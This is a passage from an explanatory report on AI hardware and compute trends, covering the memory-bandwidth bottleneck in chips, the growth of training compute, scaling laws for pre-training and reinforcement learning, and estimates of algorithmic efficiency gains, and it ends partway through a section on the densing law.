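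Edholm's law covers wireless as well. Phil Edholm, of the telecoms equipment maker Nortel, argued in the early 2000s that wired, portable and mobile data rates all double about every 18 months, and that the wireless rates are gradually catching up. The top speeds in the Ethernet and Wi-Fi standards show wireless catching up, but both doubled more slowly than he claimed. In 1999 wired Ethernet ran at up to 1 gigabit per second, 91 times as fast as Wi-Fi at 11 megabits. By 2021 Ethernet ran at up to 400 gigabits and Wi-Fi at 9.6 gigabits, a ratio of 42. Over that period Wi-Fi's top speed doubled every 2.3 years and Ethernet's every 2.5.

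Neither law limits chatbots much. A model that writes 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, at about four characters each, sends about 1,600 bits per second, which a modem from the 1980s could carry.

### The memory wall

The more serious bottleneck is the connection between an AI chip and its memory, which is only a few centimeters long. The chip keeps a model's weights, the numbers set during training, in separate memory chips and has to fetch them before it can calculate with them. Engineers call the growing gap between calculating speed and fetching speed the memory wall.

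Del Sozzo and colleagues measured memory growth on the same 102 Nvidia chips whose 16-bit computing speed doubled every 1.43 years. Memory size grew 23.4% a year, doubling every 3.3 years. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the chip can fetch per second, grew 22.6% a year, doubling every 3.4 years. Part of the bandwidth growth came from a one-time change in 2016, when Nvidia adopted high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips and connects them to the processor through a very wide interface. The best bandwidth more than doubled in that one generation.

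Two chips show what this does to the balance. The bottom row divides operations per second by bytes per second.

| | P100 (2016) | B200 (2024) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 19 trillion | 2,500 trillion | 130-fold |
| Memory size | 16 gigabytes | 192 gigabytes | 12-fold |
| Bytes fetched per second | 0.73 trillion | 8 trillion | 11-fold |
| Operations per byte fetched | 26 | 310 | 12-fold |

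To stay fully busy, the B200 has to do about 310 operations on each byte it fetches. Across all 102 chips, this requirement grew 32.5% a year, or 17-fold in a decade.

A language model writing text for one user does far fewer operations per byte than that. A model with 70 billion weights, each stored at 16 bits (two bytes), takes up 140 gigabytes. To produce one token, the chip fetches all 140 gigabytes and does one multiplication and one addition with each weight, which is 140 billion operations, or one per byte.

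- Fetching the weights takes 140 billion ÷ 8 trillion = 17.5 milliseconds.
- The arithmetic takes 140 billion ÷ 2,500 trillion = 0.056 milliseconds.

The chip spends over 99% of its time waiting for weights from memory, and can write at most 57 tokens a second. A chip with ten times the computing speed and the same memory would write no faster. Storing the weights at 4 bits cuts the fetching time to about 4.4 milliseconds per token, so the chip can write up to four times as fast. It still spends about 99% of its time waiting.

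### What this limits in AI

Companies that run models avoid much of the problem by serving many users together. The chip fetches each weight once and uses it for everyone's next token, so with about 300 users the arithmetic takes as long as the fetching. This makes each token far cheaper, but only if enough requests arrive at the same time and their data fit in memory. Someone who wants a very fast answer for a single user still pays for a mostly idle chip.

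Chip prices make the imbalance worse. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, 16-bit computing speed per dollar grew 41% a year at launch prices, while memory bandwidth per dollar grew 7.8% and memory size 9%. At those rates, a dollar buys 31 times as much computing speed after ten years, but only about twice as much bandwidth. A forecast based on computing speed per dollar will therefore be much too optimistic for work that depends on memory, unless developers find ways to fetch less data.

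Long contexts use up memory that could have held other users' data. For each token it has read, a model normally stores intermediate results, called the key-value cache, to avoid recomputing them. Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights has 80 layers, and each layer stores two sets of 8 × 128 numbers per token at two bytes per number, or about 0.33 megabytes per token in total. A context of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 33 gigabytes. A B200 has 52 gigabytes left after loading the weights, enough for only one such user. The chip also has to fetch that user's whole cache for every new token, and one fetch can't serve other users unless their texts begin the same way. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that the longest context windows have grown 30-fold a year, while memory per chip has grown by less than a quarter. Developers have had to close that gap by shrinking the cache or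 spreading it over more chips.

Slow memory limits training less because the chip processes many tokens at once and reuses each weight thousands of times. But training needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Nvidia's direct links between chips went from 160 gigabytes per second in the P100's generation to 1,800 in the B200's. That 11-fold gain matches the gain in memory bandwidth but is far smaller than the 130-fold gain in computing speed. The links reach only nearby chips, usually in the same rack. Beyond the rack, each chip's network connection typically carries 50 gigabytes per second in each direction, compared with 900 on the direct link, so developers try to split a model so that the heaviest traffic stays within the rack.

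## How fast does training compute grow, and what does it buy?

A dollar buys roughly 30% to 50% more chip performance each year. The training compute of the largest AI models has grown much faster, about fivefold a year since 2020, because developers also buy more chips and run them for longer. Each tenfold increase in compute brings a small and fairly regular fall in the model's prediction error.

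### Estimates since 2018

The first well-known estimate of how fast training compute grows came from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, in 2018. Where they could, they counted the operations in one pass through a model and multiplied by the number of passes in training. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming that chips ran at a third of their peak speed. The two methods agreed within 8% for AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, though Amodei and Hernandez aimed only to be within a factor of two or three. Training compute grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program of 2017, doubling every 3.4 months. Before 2012, it had doubled about every two years.

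The trend broke almost at once. If training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, it would have grown 550-fold by May 2020, when OpenAI released the language model GPT-3. GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, according to an analysis by Alex Lyzhov that Sevilla, Heim and colleagues cite in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022).

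Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 milestone systems, compared with Amodei and Hernandez's 15. They found that training compute doubled about every 21 months up to 2010 and about every six months from 2010 to 2022. They also separated a group of very large models, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, whose compute doubled only every ten months. They chose these models partly by intuition and warned that the slower growth might be noise.

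The large-model estimate, a doubling every ten months, was probably too slow. The largest models in its dataset used 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Doubling every ten months from the end of 2021 gives about 2 × 10²⁴ by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵, nine times as much. The same analysis, from 2024, attributes the errors in both this estimate and OpenAI's to AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used far more compute than anything else of their time, mostly to simulate games. OpenAI's trend line was too steep because it ended with them, and the large-model line was too flat because it started near them.

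Epoch AI found that, without those two programs, training compute grew 4.2-fold a year after 2018 among models that were in the top ten by compute when they came out. Including them lowers the rate to 3.3-fold. Training compute for language models grew faster, at 9.5-fold a year from 2017 to 2024, but it started low and slowed to about fivefold a year once these models caught up with the largest systems around 2020. Epoch AI also found that hyperbolic growth fit the data no better than exponential growth.

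| Estimate | Models counted | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 prominent systems | 2012–2017 | 11.5-fold | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 98 milestone systems | 2010–2022 | 4.4-fold | 5.6 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 16 very large systems | 2015–2022 | 2.3-fold | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest at any time | 2018–2024 | 4.2-fold | 5.8 months |
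| Epoch AI, 2026 | Frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5-fold | 5.2 months |

Applied only to models from before GPT-3, Epoch AI's method gives training compute growth of 3.2-fold a year for notable models in general and 6.9-fold for the largest ones. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at those rates, a forecaster in 2020 would have predicted that the largest model of March 2023 would take between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The estimate for GPT-4 falls inside that range, but the range spans nearly an order of magnitude after less than three years.

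Epoch AI currently estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. The largest training run it knows of is xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 1,700 times GPT-3's compute, or growth of 4.3-fold a year between the two models. Growth since then is much less clear because Epoch AI has little data on the leading companies' unpublished models after early 2025, so its estimate mostly covers 2020 to 2025.

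### Spending, chips and time

Training compute is the money spent multiplied by compute per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of the largest training runs grows 3.5-fold a year and compute per dollar grows 1.49-fold.

3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2

The product of the two factors matches the fivefold trend within its margin of error. On a logarithmic scale, where they add, spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth. The match is weaker than it looks because the price-performance figure covers only 2023 to 2025. If price-performance grew at a longer-run rate of 35% a year, the product would be 4.7.

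For large models since 2018, more chips account for about 40% of the growth in training compute, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. Epoch AI found that the number of chips per run grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of the run 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold.

Run length will be the first of these to stop growing. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives a slightly lower growth rate for it, 1.4-fold a year, and says runs much longer than a year are unlikely. A developer that trains for two years finishes with old chips and old methods, and a rival that starts a year later can overtake it. At 1.4-fold a year, run length would grow from three months to a year in about four years. If it then stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute growth would fall from 4.8-fold a year to 3.4-fold.

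### Why fivefold growth can't last

The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. If the computing power used for the largest training run grows fivefold a year while the amount sold grows 2.5-fold, that run's share of new capacity doubles every year.

That share is still tiny. An H100 chip running at a third of its peak for a year does about 10²² operations, so Grok 4's training took roughly 50,000 H100-years. Companies bought chips equal to about 13 million H100s in 2025, based on totals in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so the run needed 0.4% of a year's new capacity. If the share doubled annually, one run would need everything the industry sells in a year after eight years. Growth has to slow well before that, because developers also need chips for experiments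 and for serving customers.

The companies' share of the world's chips is a nearer limit on growth. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If both companies quadruple their compute each year while the total triples, a 20% share becomes 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's total.

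Keeping up fourfold growth after that would require the whole industry's spending to grow 2.7-fold a year, if price-performance kept improving by 49% a year. Spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to reach about $19 trillion in 2030, close to a fifth of what the world now produces. Epoch AI concludes that this could only happen if AI sped up economic growth dramatically. In 2018, OpenAI cited a world hardware budget of $1 trillion a year as a sign that absolute limits were far away.

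AI companies haven't yet run out of money for compute. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The cloud companies that build most of the data centers are closer to their financial limits. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course in June 2026 to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Once it does, they have to borrow, raise money or draw down savings. In an August case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI still considered financing unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

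Construction and power will limit how fast training compute grows over the next few years. A one-gigawatt data center costs about $38 billion up front and takes about two years to build, so a company that wants one at the end of 2028 has to start around now. OpenAI's data centers had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. OpenAI internally forecasts more than 10 in 2027. If that means 12, growth would slow from threefold to 2.5-fold a year, and building the additional sites would cost about $380 billion.

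The largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. If it were devoted to one training run for three months at a third of its peak speed, it could do about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4, it will reach almost exactly that figure in November 2026, so the trend is still physically possible on one site. But Epoch AI expects the largest site in January 2028 to be Meta's Hyperion, with the power of 3.7 million H100s. The largest site would then have grown only about 2.2-fold a year, and a training run on the trend would need three times as much compute as Hyperion could deliver in three months. To stay on the trend, a developer would have to train for longer or spread the run over several sites, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI with GPT-4.5.

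### Scaling laws

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its error, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a test text. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e⁻², or about 14%.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes, with up to 1.5 billion parameters (another word for weights). They found that loss followed a power law in whichever resource was scarce:

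L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data and C is training compute in petaflop/s-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The first formula assumes plenty of data, the second assumes a large enough model, and the third assumes that compute is split optimally between model size and data. The large constants depend on the vocabulary and have no deeper meaning. The exponents determine how fast loss falls. Multiplying compute by ten multiplies loss by 10^(−0.050), or 0.89, an 11% fall. Halving the loss requires 20 doublings of compute, a millionfold increase, which would take almost nine years at fivefold growth a year.

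These formulas let loss fall all the way to zero, which can't happen, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues knew the curves had to flatten but saw no sign of it in their data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added a floor:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal model, which comes from the unpredictability of the text itself. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on limited data. Training takes about 6ND operations, because processing each token takes two operations per parameter and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

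The two teams disagreed about how to use additional compute. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model about 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times the data, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about 3.2-fold. Hoffmann's team traced part of the difference to the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments made during training and should shrink over the course of a run. Kaplan's team had used the same learning-rate schedule for every run length, which made their results for shorter runs worse than necessary. Most of their models were also very small.

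Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their advice. They trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks and, being smaller, needed less compute to run.

Their advice was better than their published formula. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colors of a chart and refitted the curve. The published coefficients implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had used 20. One of the original team's leaders confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with Chinchilla:

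L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

The table applies this formula to Chinchilla and to models with 10, 100 and 1,000 times its compute, with the extra compute divided equally between model size and data.

| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
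| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.025 | 0.021 | 1.863 |

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss, the part above the floor, by 34%, but the first cuts total loss by only 2.7%. Even an ideal model, with its loss at the floor, would typically give the right token a probability of only 16%, compared with 14% for Chinchilla.

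The last three rows are rough forecasts, because the largest model used to fit the formula had about 16 billion parameters. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports a test that fitted the formula to the lower-compute runs in the same data and used it to predict runs with up to 50 times as much compute. The predictions were poor and got worse as the gap in compute widened, although the formula fits well when fitted to all the data. At the current pace, training compute grows 50-fold in less than two and a half years. Hoffmann and colleagues mainly used the formula to choose the balance between model size and data, which is easier than predicting the loss of the next generation of models.

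### Turning compute into progress over time

Scaling laws have no time in them, but compute has grown exponentially with time, and the two combine as cost and production do in Sahal's identity. Write R for the reducible loss and suppose it falls as a power of compute, while compute grows at a continuous rate g:

R = R₀ × (C/C₀)^(−κ)

C = C₀ × e^(gt)

Substituting the second into the first gives

R = R₀ × e^(−κgt)

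So the reducible loss falls by a constant percentage each year, because the growth of compute offsets its steeply diminishing returns. A 34% fall per tenfold increase in compute means κ is about 0.18, which gives the following rates.

| Growth of training compute | Yearly fall in reducible loss | Time to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year | 25% | 2.4 years |
| 2.5-fold a year, the pace of chip sales | 15% | 4.2 years |
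| 1.49-fold a year, with flat spending | 7% | 9.8 years |

If compute for the largest training runs could grow only as fast as chip sales, this kind of progress would take nearly twice as long. If developers stopped increasing their budgets, it would take four times as long. Better algorithms would reduce the slowdown.

Lu (2025), in *The Race to Efficiency*, makes a similar calculation with power use held constant, so that all growth comes from more efficient chips and software. With an exponent of 0.048, cutting the loss by 32% takes 3,000 times the first year's compute. That would take 3,000 years with no gains in efficiency, about 20 years if efficiency doubles every two years, as in Moore's law, and about six years if it doubles every six months. These exact figures mean little, because the model has no floor on loss and may predict cuts that are impossible. It also assumes constant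 power use, whereas developers have increased theirs. But the calculation still shows how heavily progress depends on continued growth in compute.

### Loss is not usefulness

Knowing that reducible loss falls 25% a year isn't enough to predict what a model will be able to do. According to the corrected formula, Chinchilla's loss should be about 1.3% lower than Gopher's, yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than seven points higher than Gopher. Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with whether an answer is right. If a model gets better at predicting the few tokens that a proof or program depends on, it may become far more useful while its average loss barely changes.

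The formulas also describe only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Since late 2024, developers have put a growing share of their effort into two other uses of compute. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In run-time reasoning, the finished model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. A forecast that puts total training compute into Hoffmann and colleagues' formula counts RL compute as pre-training compute.

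### Curves for reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for an equivalent law for RL. They measured the share of 1,000 held-out math problems that a model solved, and found that an S-curve fitted more reliably than a power law:

R_C = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R_C is the success rate after RL compute C, R₀ is the starting rate, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, 10 times C_mid gives 91% of the possible gain and 100 times gives 99%.

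In the largest test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training for an 8-billion-parameter model, and the results stayed close to it as training continued to 100,000. They also found that the ceiling depends on the training method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while many other popular adjustments changed only how fast the model approached it. Some methods that looked best in short runs had lower ceilings.

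This is useful for choosing a method, but the forecasts extended to only two to three times the compute used in the fit. By comparison, OpenAI's RL compute grew more than tenfold between its first reasoning model, o1, and its successor, o3. The ceiling is also specific to one model and one method, and larger models had higher ceilings. A series of S-curves, each with a higher ceiling than the last, could still produce steady progress.

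Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that the reliability of such forecasts depends on the training problems and the skill being tested. In their theory, both an S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute can approximate the same learning process over a limited range. A good fit over part of a run therefore can't establish that a ceiling is nearby. Early data pose the same problem for any logistic curve.

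Researchers also disagree about what RL compute achieves. Some think RL mostly makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce. Cheng and colleagues tested this by giving models 1,024 attempts at each problem. After RL, the models usually solved more math problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts, which suggests they had narrowed their approach. But on a planning task that the original model rarely solved, RL raised first-attempt success from 3.8% to 9.9% and success within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. After RL, about 13% of one model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original. RL can apparently either narrow a model's reasoning or extend it, depending on the task, so a curve fitted to first-attempt scores captures only part of RL's effect.

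### Reasoning at run time

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses OpenAI's published benchmark results to compare reinforcement learning (RL) with run-time reasoning. He estimates that matching the gain from a 100-fold increase in run-time compute typically takes a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. At fivefold growth a year, that increase takes nearly six years. Ord argues that RL has brought large gains so far only because it started from a very low base, and that most further gains will have to come from longer reasoning, which costs money each time the model is used.

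RL compute did start from a low base. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pre-training, according to Khatri and colleagues. A developer starting from that ratio can increase RL compute about 27-fold before it matches pre-training. Epoch AI made the same point after the release of o3. Tenfold increases every few months would bring RL compute up to the level of the largest training runs within about a year, and after that it could grow no faster than training compute as a whole.

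In a reply to Ord, Epoch AI accepts much of his analysis, including that longer reasoning is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already sometimes do. It adds that RL can also let models solve tasks they couldn't solve with any amount of run-time reasoning. But it thinks Ord may overstate two points. Longer reasoning may not stay expensive, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. The data on RL scaling are also thin, and RL methods have probably become more efficient since o1 and o3. The criticism of the data seems right, because a ratio drawn from one company's early models could easily be off by an order of magnitude, and nobody outside the companies can check it against newer ones.

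The same lack of data makes it hard to tell how fast pre-training is still growing. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* argues that this growth stalled in the last year or two and that longer reasoning produced most of the recent progress. If so, a forecaster who extends the fivefold trend and applies a pre-training scaling law will get the wrong answer even if total compute stays on trend. Testing this would require knowing how developers divide their compute between pre-training and RL, but the leading companies rarely publish even the total.

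## How fast do better algorithms cut the cost of AI?

Scaling laws describe how much models improve with extra compute when the training method stays the same. Researchers also keep improving the methods, so it takes less compute to train and run a model of a given ability. Estimates of this reduction range from about twofold to sixtyfold a year. Engineers measured the same kind of progress in ordinary software long before language models existed, and their figures varied just as widely.

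### Software before language models

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor, and an optimizing compiler rearranges them to run faster. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting proposed a counterpart to Moore's law for compilers. Scott's *On Proebsting's Law* gives the rule as a doubling in the speed of typical programs every 18 years. Proebsting's rough calculation was that switching on all of a compiler's optimizations made a typical program about four times faster, after about 36 years of work on optimization. That is two doublings in 36 years, or 3.9% a year. At that rate, a program compiled with a 25-year-old compiler runs 2.6 times slower than with a current one, while chips that double in speed every two years become 5,800 times faster in 25 years. A later essay also titled *On Proebsting's Law* (2022) quotes Proebsting's suggestion that researchers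 turn to something else, perhaps "programmer productivity".

Solvers for linear programming are at the other extreme. Linear programming finds the best plan, such as the cheapest production schedule, when the goal and all the constraints are linear. The best-known figure comes from the German mathematician Martin Grötschel, whom the American president's science advisers cited in 2010. He estimated that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold gain. Machines became about 1,000 times faster and algorithms about 43,000 times faster, so the algorithms doubled in speed about once a year.

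In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) found rates between these extremes. The domains were logic solvers, chess and Go programs, physics simulations, factoring large numbers, some kinds of machine learning, and mixed integer programming, a harder form of linear programming in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Better algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, and progress was fairly smooth from year to year. If this comparison is on a logarithmic scale and better hardware doubles performance every two years, better algorithms double it every two to four years.

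The rates vary partly because some programmers have more freedom than others. A compiler has to preserve what the program does, so it can usually make each step faster but can't replace the method, whereas someone designing an algorithm can. Sorting a list by comparing every pair of items takes about n² steps for n items, while better methods take about n × log₂ n. That makes them about 100 times faster on 1,000 items and 50,000 times faster on a million. So the same invention can look like slow or fast progress, depending on the size of the problem.

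People also tend to measure progress where there has been a lot of it. AI Impacts notes that mixed integer programming drew attention because its performance had already improved so much, and that progress on other optimization problems was less consistent. Thompson and Sherry (2022) similarly complained in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* that many bold claims about algorithmic progress rested on poor data or a few narrow problems. They went through 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers to get a broader sample.

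### Measuring efficiency at fixed performance

Machine learning tasks, unlike sorting, have no natural measure of difficulty, so researchers choose a level of performance and measure how much compute it takes to train a model that reaches it. If an old method needs m times as much compute as a new one to reach that level, the gain in algorithmic efficiency is m. A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by the gain since some base year. For example, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, using methods 100 times as efficient as the base year's, has an effective compute of 10²⁷ FLOP.

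Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured algorithmic progress in image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Efficiency doubled every 16 months, or grew about 1.7-fold a year. OpenAI compared that rate with a doubling every ten months for DNA sequencing and every two years for transistor density.

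The best-known estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who fitted a statistical model to the published results of hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is equivalent to a 2.8-fold gain each year and a 22,000-fold gain over the period.

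This method has a weakness that retraining old models avoids. Later language models had better algorithms but also used far more compute, so the regression has to separate the effects of two things that rose together, as Nordhaus's formula had to separate time from production. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this may make the total gain about ten times smaller. That would lower the yearly rate from 2.8-fold to about 2.2-fold. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, wrote in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) that it is "tricky to quantify just how important" algorithmic progress is.

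### Do the gains depend on scale?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They started with a small modern language model, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements cut compute by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements they tested cut it 7.9-fold, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for three things they didn't test (better training data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights on each token) raises the total to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

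Much of the missing factor appears only in larger models. Until 2017 the standard language model was the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. The Transformer, which replaced it, can look directly at any earlier token. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. They extended both loss curves to the compute used by notable models in 2023.

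| Source of the gain, 2012 to 2023 | Gain at 2023 compute levels |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance of model size and data (Chinchilla) | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | 3,360-fold |

The first two rows make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total, equivalent to an improvement of about 2.1-fold a year, is lower than Ho and colleagues' estimate by a factor of 6.5. Better data or many small inventions might explain the gap.

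The 352-fold figure is the least reliable of these numbers. The largest Transformer in the experiment had 29 million parameters, about 2,400 times fewer than Chinchilla, and over such a long extrapolation a small change in the slope of either curve changes the result a lot. Researchers have also spent years learning how to tune large Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. But the gap already widens with scale within the experiment, so that finding doesn't depend on the extrapolation.

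A little algebra shows why this matters for forecasts. Suppose reducible loss falls as a power of compute under both methods, but faster under the new one:

R_old = a × C^(−p)

R_new = b × C^(−q), with q > p

To match a model that the new method trained with compute C, the old method needs compute C_old such that a × C_old^(−p) = b × C^(−q). Solving for C_old and dividing by C gives the efficiency gain:

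m = (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

If p is 0.15 and q is 0.20, the measured gain m grows as the cube root of compute C, so each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the gain even if nobody invents anything. The sorting example worked the same way, with n in place of C.

Gundlach and colleagues consider a developer who trains the same design, a Transformer with a mixture of experts, with 4.1 times as much compute each year. The developer's efficiency grows 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. A forecaster who attributes the 63% growth to new inventions will therefore overestimate future progress.

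Since m grows 63% a year while compute grows 4.1-fold, m grows roughly as C^0.35. If compute grew fivefold a year, this source alone would add 75% a year to measured efficiency. If compute grew 2.5-fold, the pace of chip sales, it would add only 37%. If much of algorithmic progress is of this kind, slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress, and a forecast that multiplies compute by a fixed yearly efficiency gain would be too optimistic.

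Smaller developers have also gained less than the totals suggest. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, better algorithms might have made training only about 20 times more efficient over the whole period, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give in ten years. Researchers without much compute may never discover methods that help only at large scale, because those methods look unimpressive in small experiments.

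Their list of inventions stops in 2023, before reasoning models. They cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the move to reasoning was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though it made the models more expensive to run.

### Catching up with an existing model

The estimates so far mostly follow the methods developers used as they advanced. Another measure is how quickly other developers can reduce the compute needed to match an ability that some model already has. The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues that this catch-up rate may be about 60-fold a year. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP when it was new would take less than 2 × 10²³ a year later.

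The post sorts models into levels of capability and measures how fast the compute needed to reach each level falls. Commenters objected that a few unusual models might account for the result. The author replied that three levels without those models still showed falls of 16- to 26-fold a year. Many proprietary models are also missing because nobody outside the companies knows their compute. The author expects this to make the estimate too low, but concedes that it can also make it too high. If the first model with known compute at some level is one that used an unusually large amount, such as xAI's Grok, the models that follow it will look very efficient.

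| What improved | Gain per year |
|---|---|
| Compilers (Proebsting's law) | 1.04-fold |
| One linear programming problem, 1988–2003 | 2.0-fold |
| Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Language models, 2012–2023 (Ho and colleagues) | 2.8-fold |
| Language models, 2012–2023 (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.1-fold |
| Catching up with existing models, excluding the outliers | 16- to 26-fold |
| Catching up with existing models, headline estimate | 60-fold |

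The last rows measure how fast developers catch up with the frontier, so averaging them with the rows above would be misleading. A developer who is catching up can use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. The small model benefits from the stronger model's training, but that compute isn't counted in its own total. Developers at the frontier can't do this because they have no stronger model to copy. A late developer also knows which benchmarks matter and can choose training data to suit them. The catch-up rate is therefore better for estimating how soon an ability will spread, while the two- to threefold rates are better for estimating how much algorithms add to the largest training runs.

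The best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card lag the frontier by a year or less on several measures, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. This is consistent with fast catch-up, but distillation and benchmark-focused training would also produce a short lag on benchmarks.

### The densing law

The densing law is about the size of models rather than their training compute. Chaojun Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua University proposed it in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), and a journal version followed in 2025. They define a model's capability density as

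ρ = N_eff / N

N is the number of parameters in the model, and N_eff is the number a model from a fixed reference family would need to perform equally well. A model with 7 billion parameters that matches a reference model with 14 billion has a density of 2.

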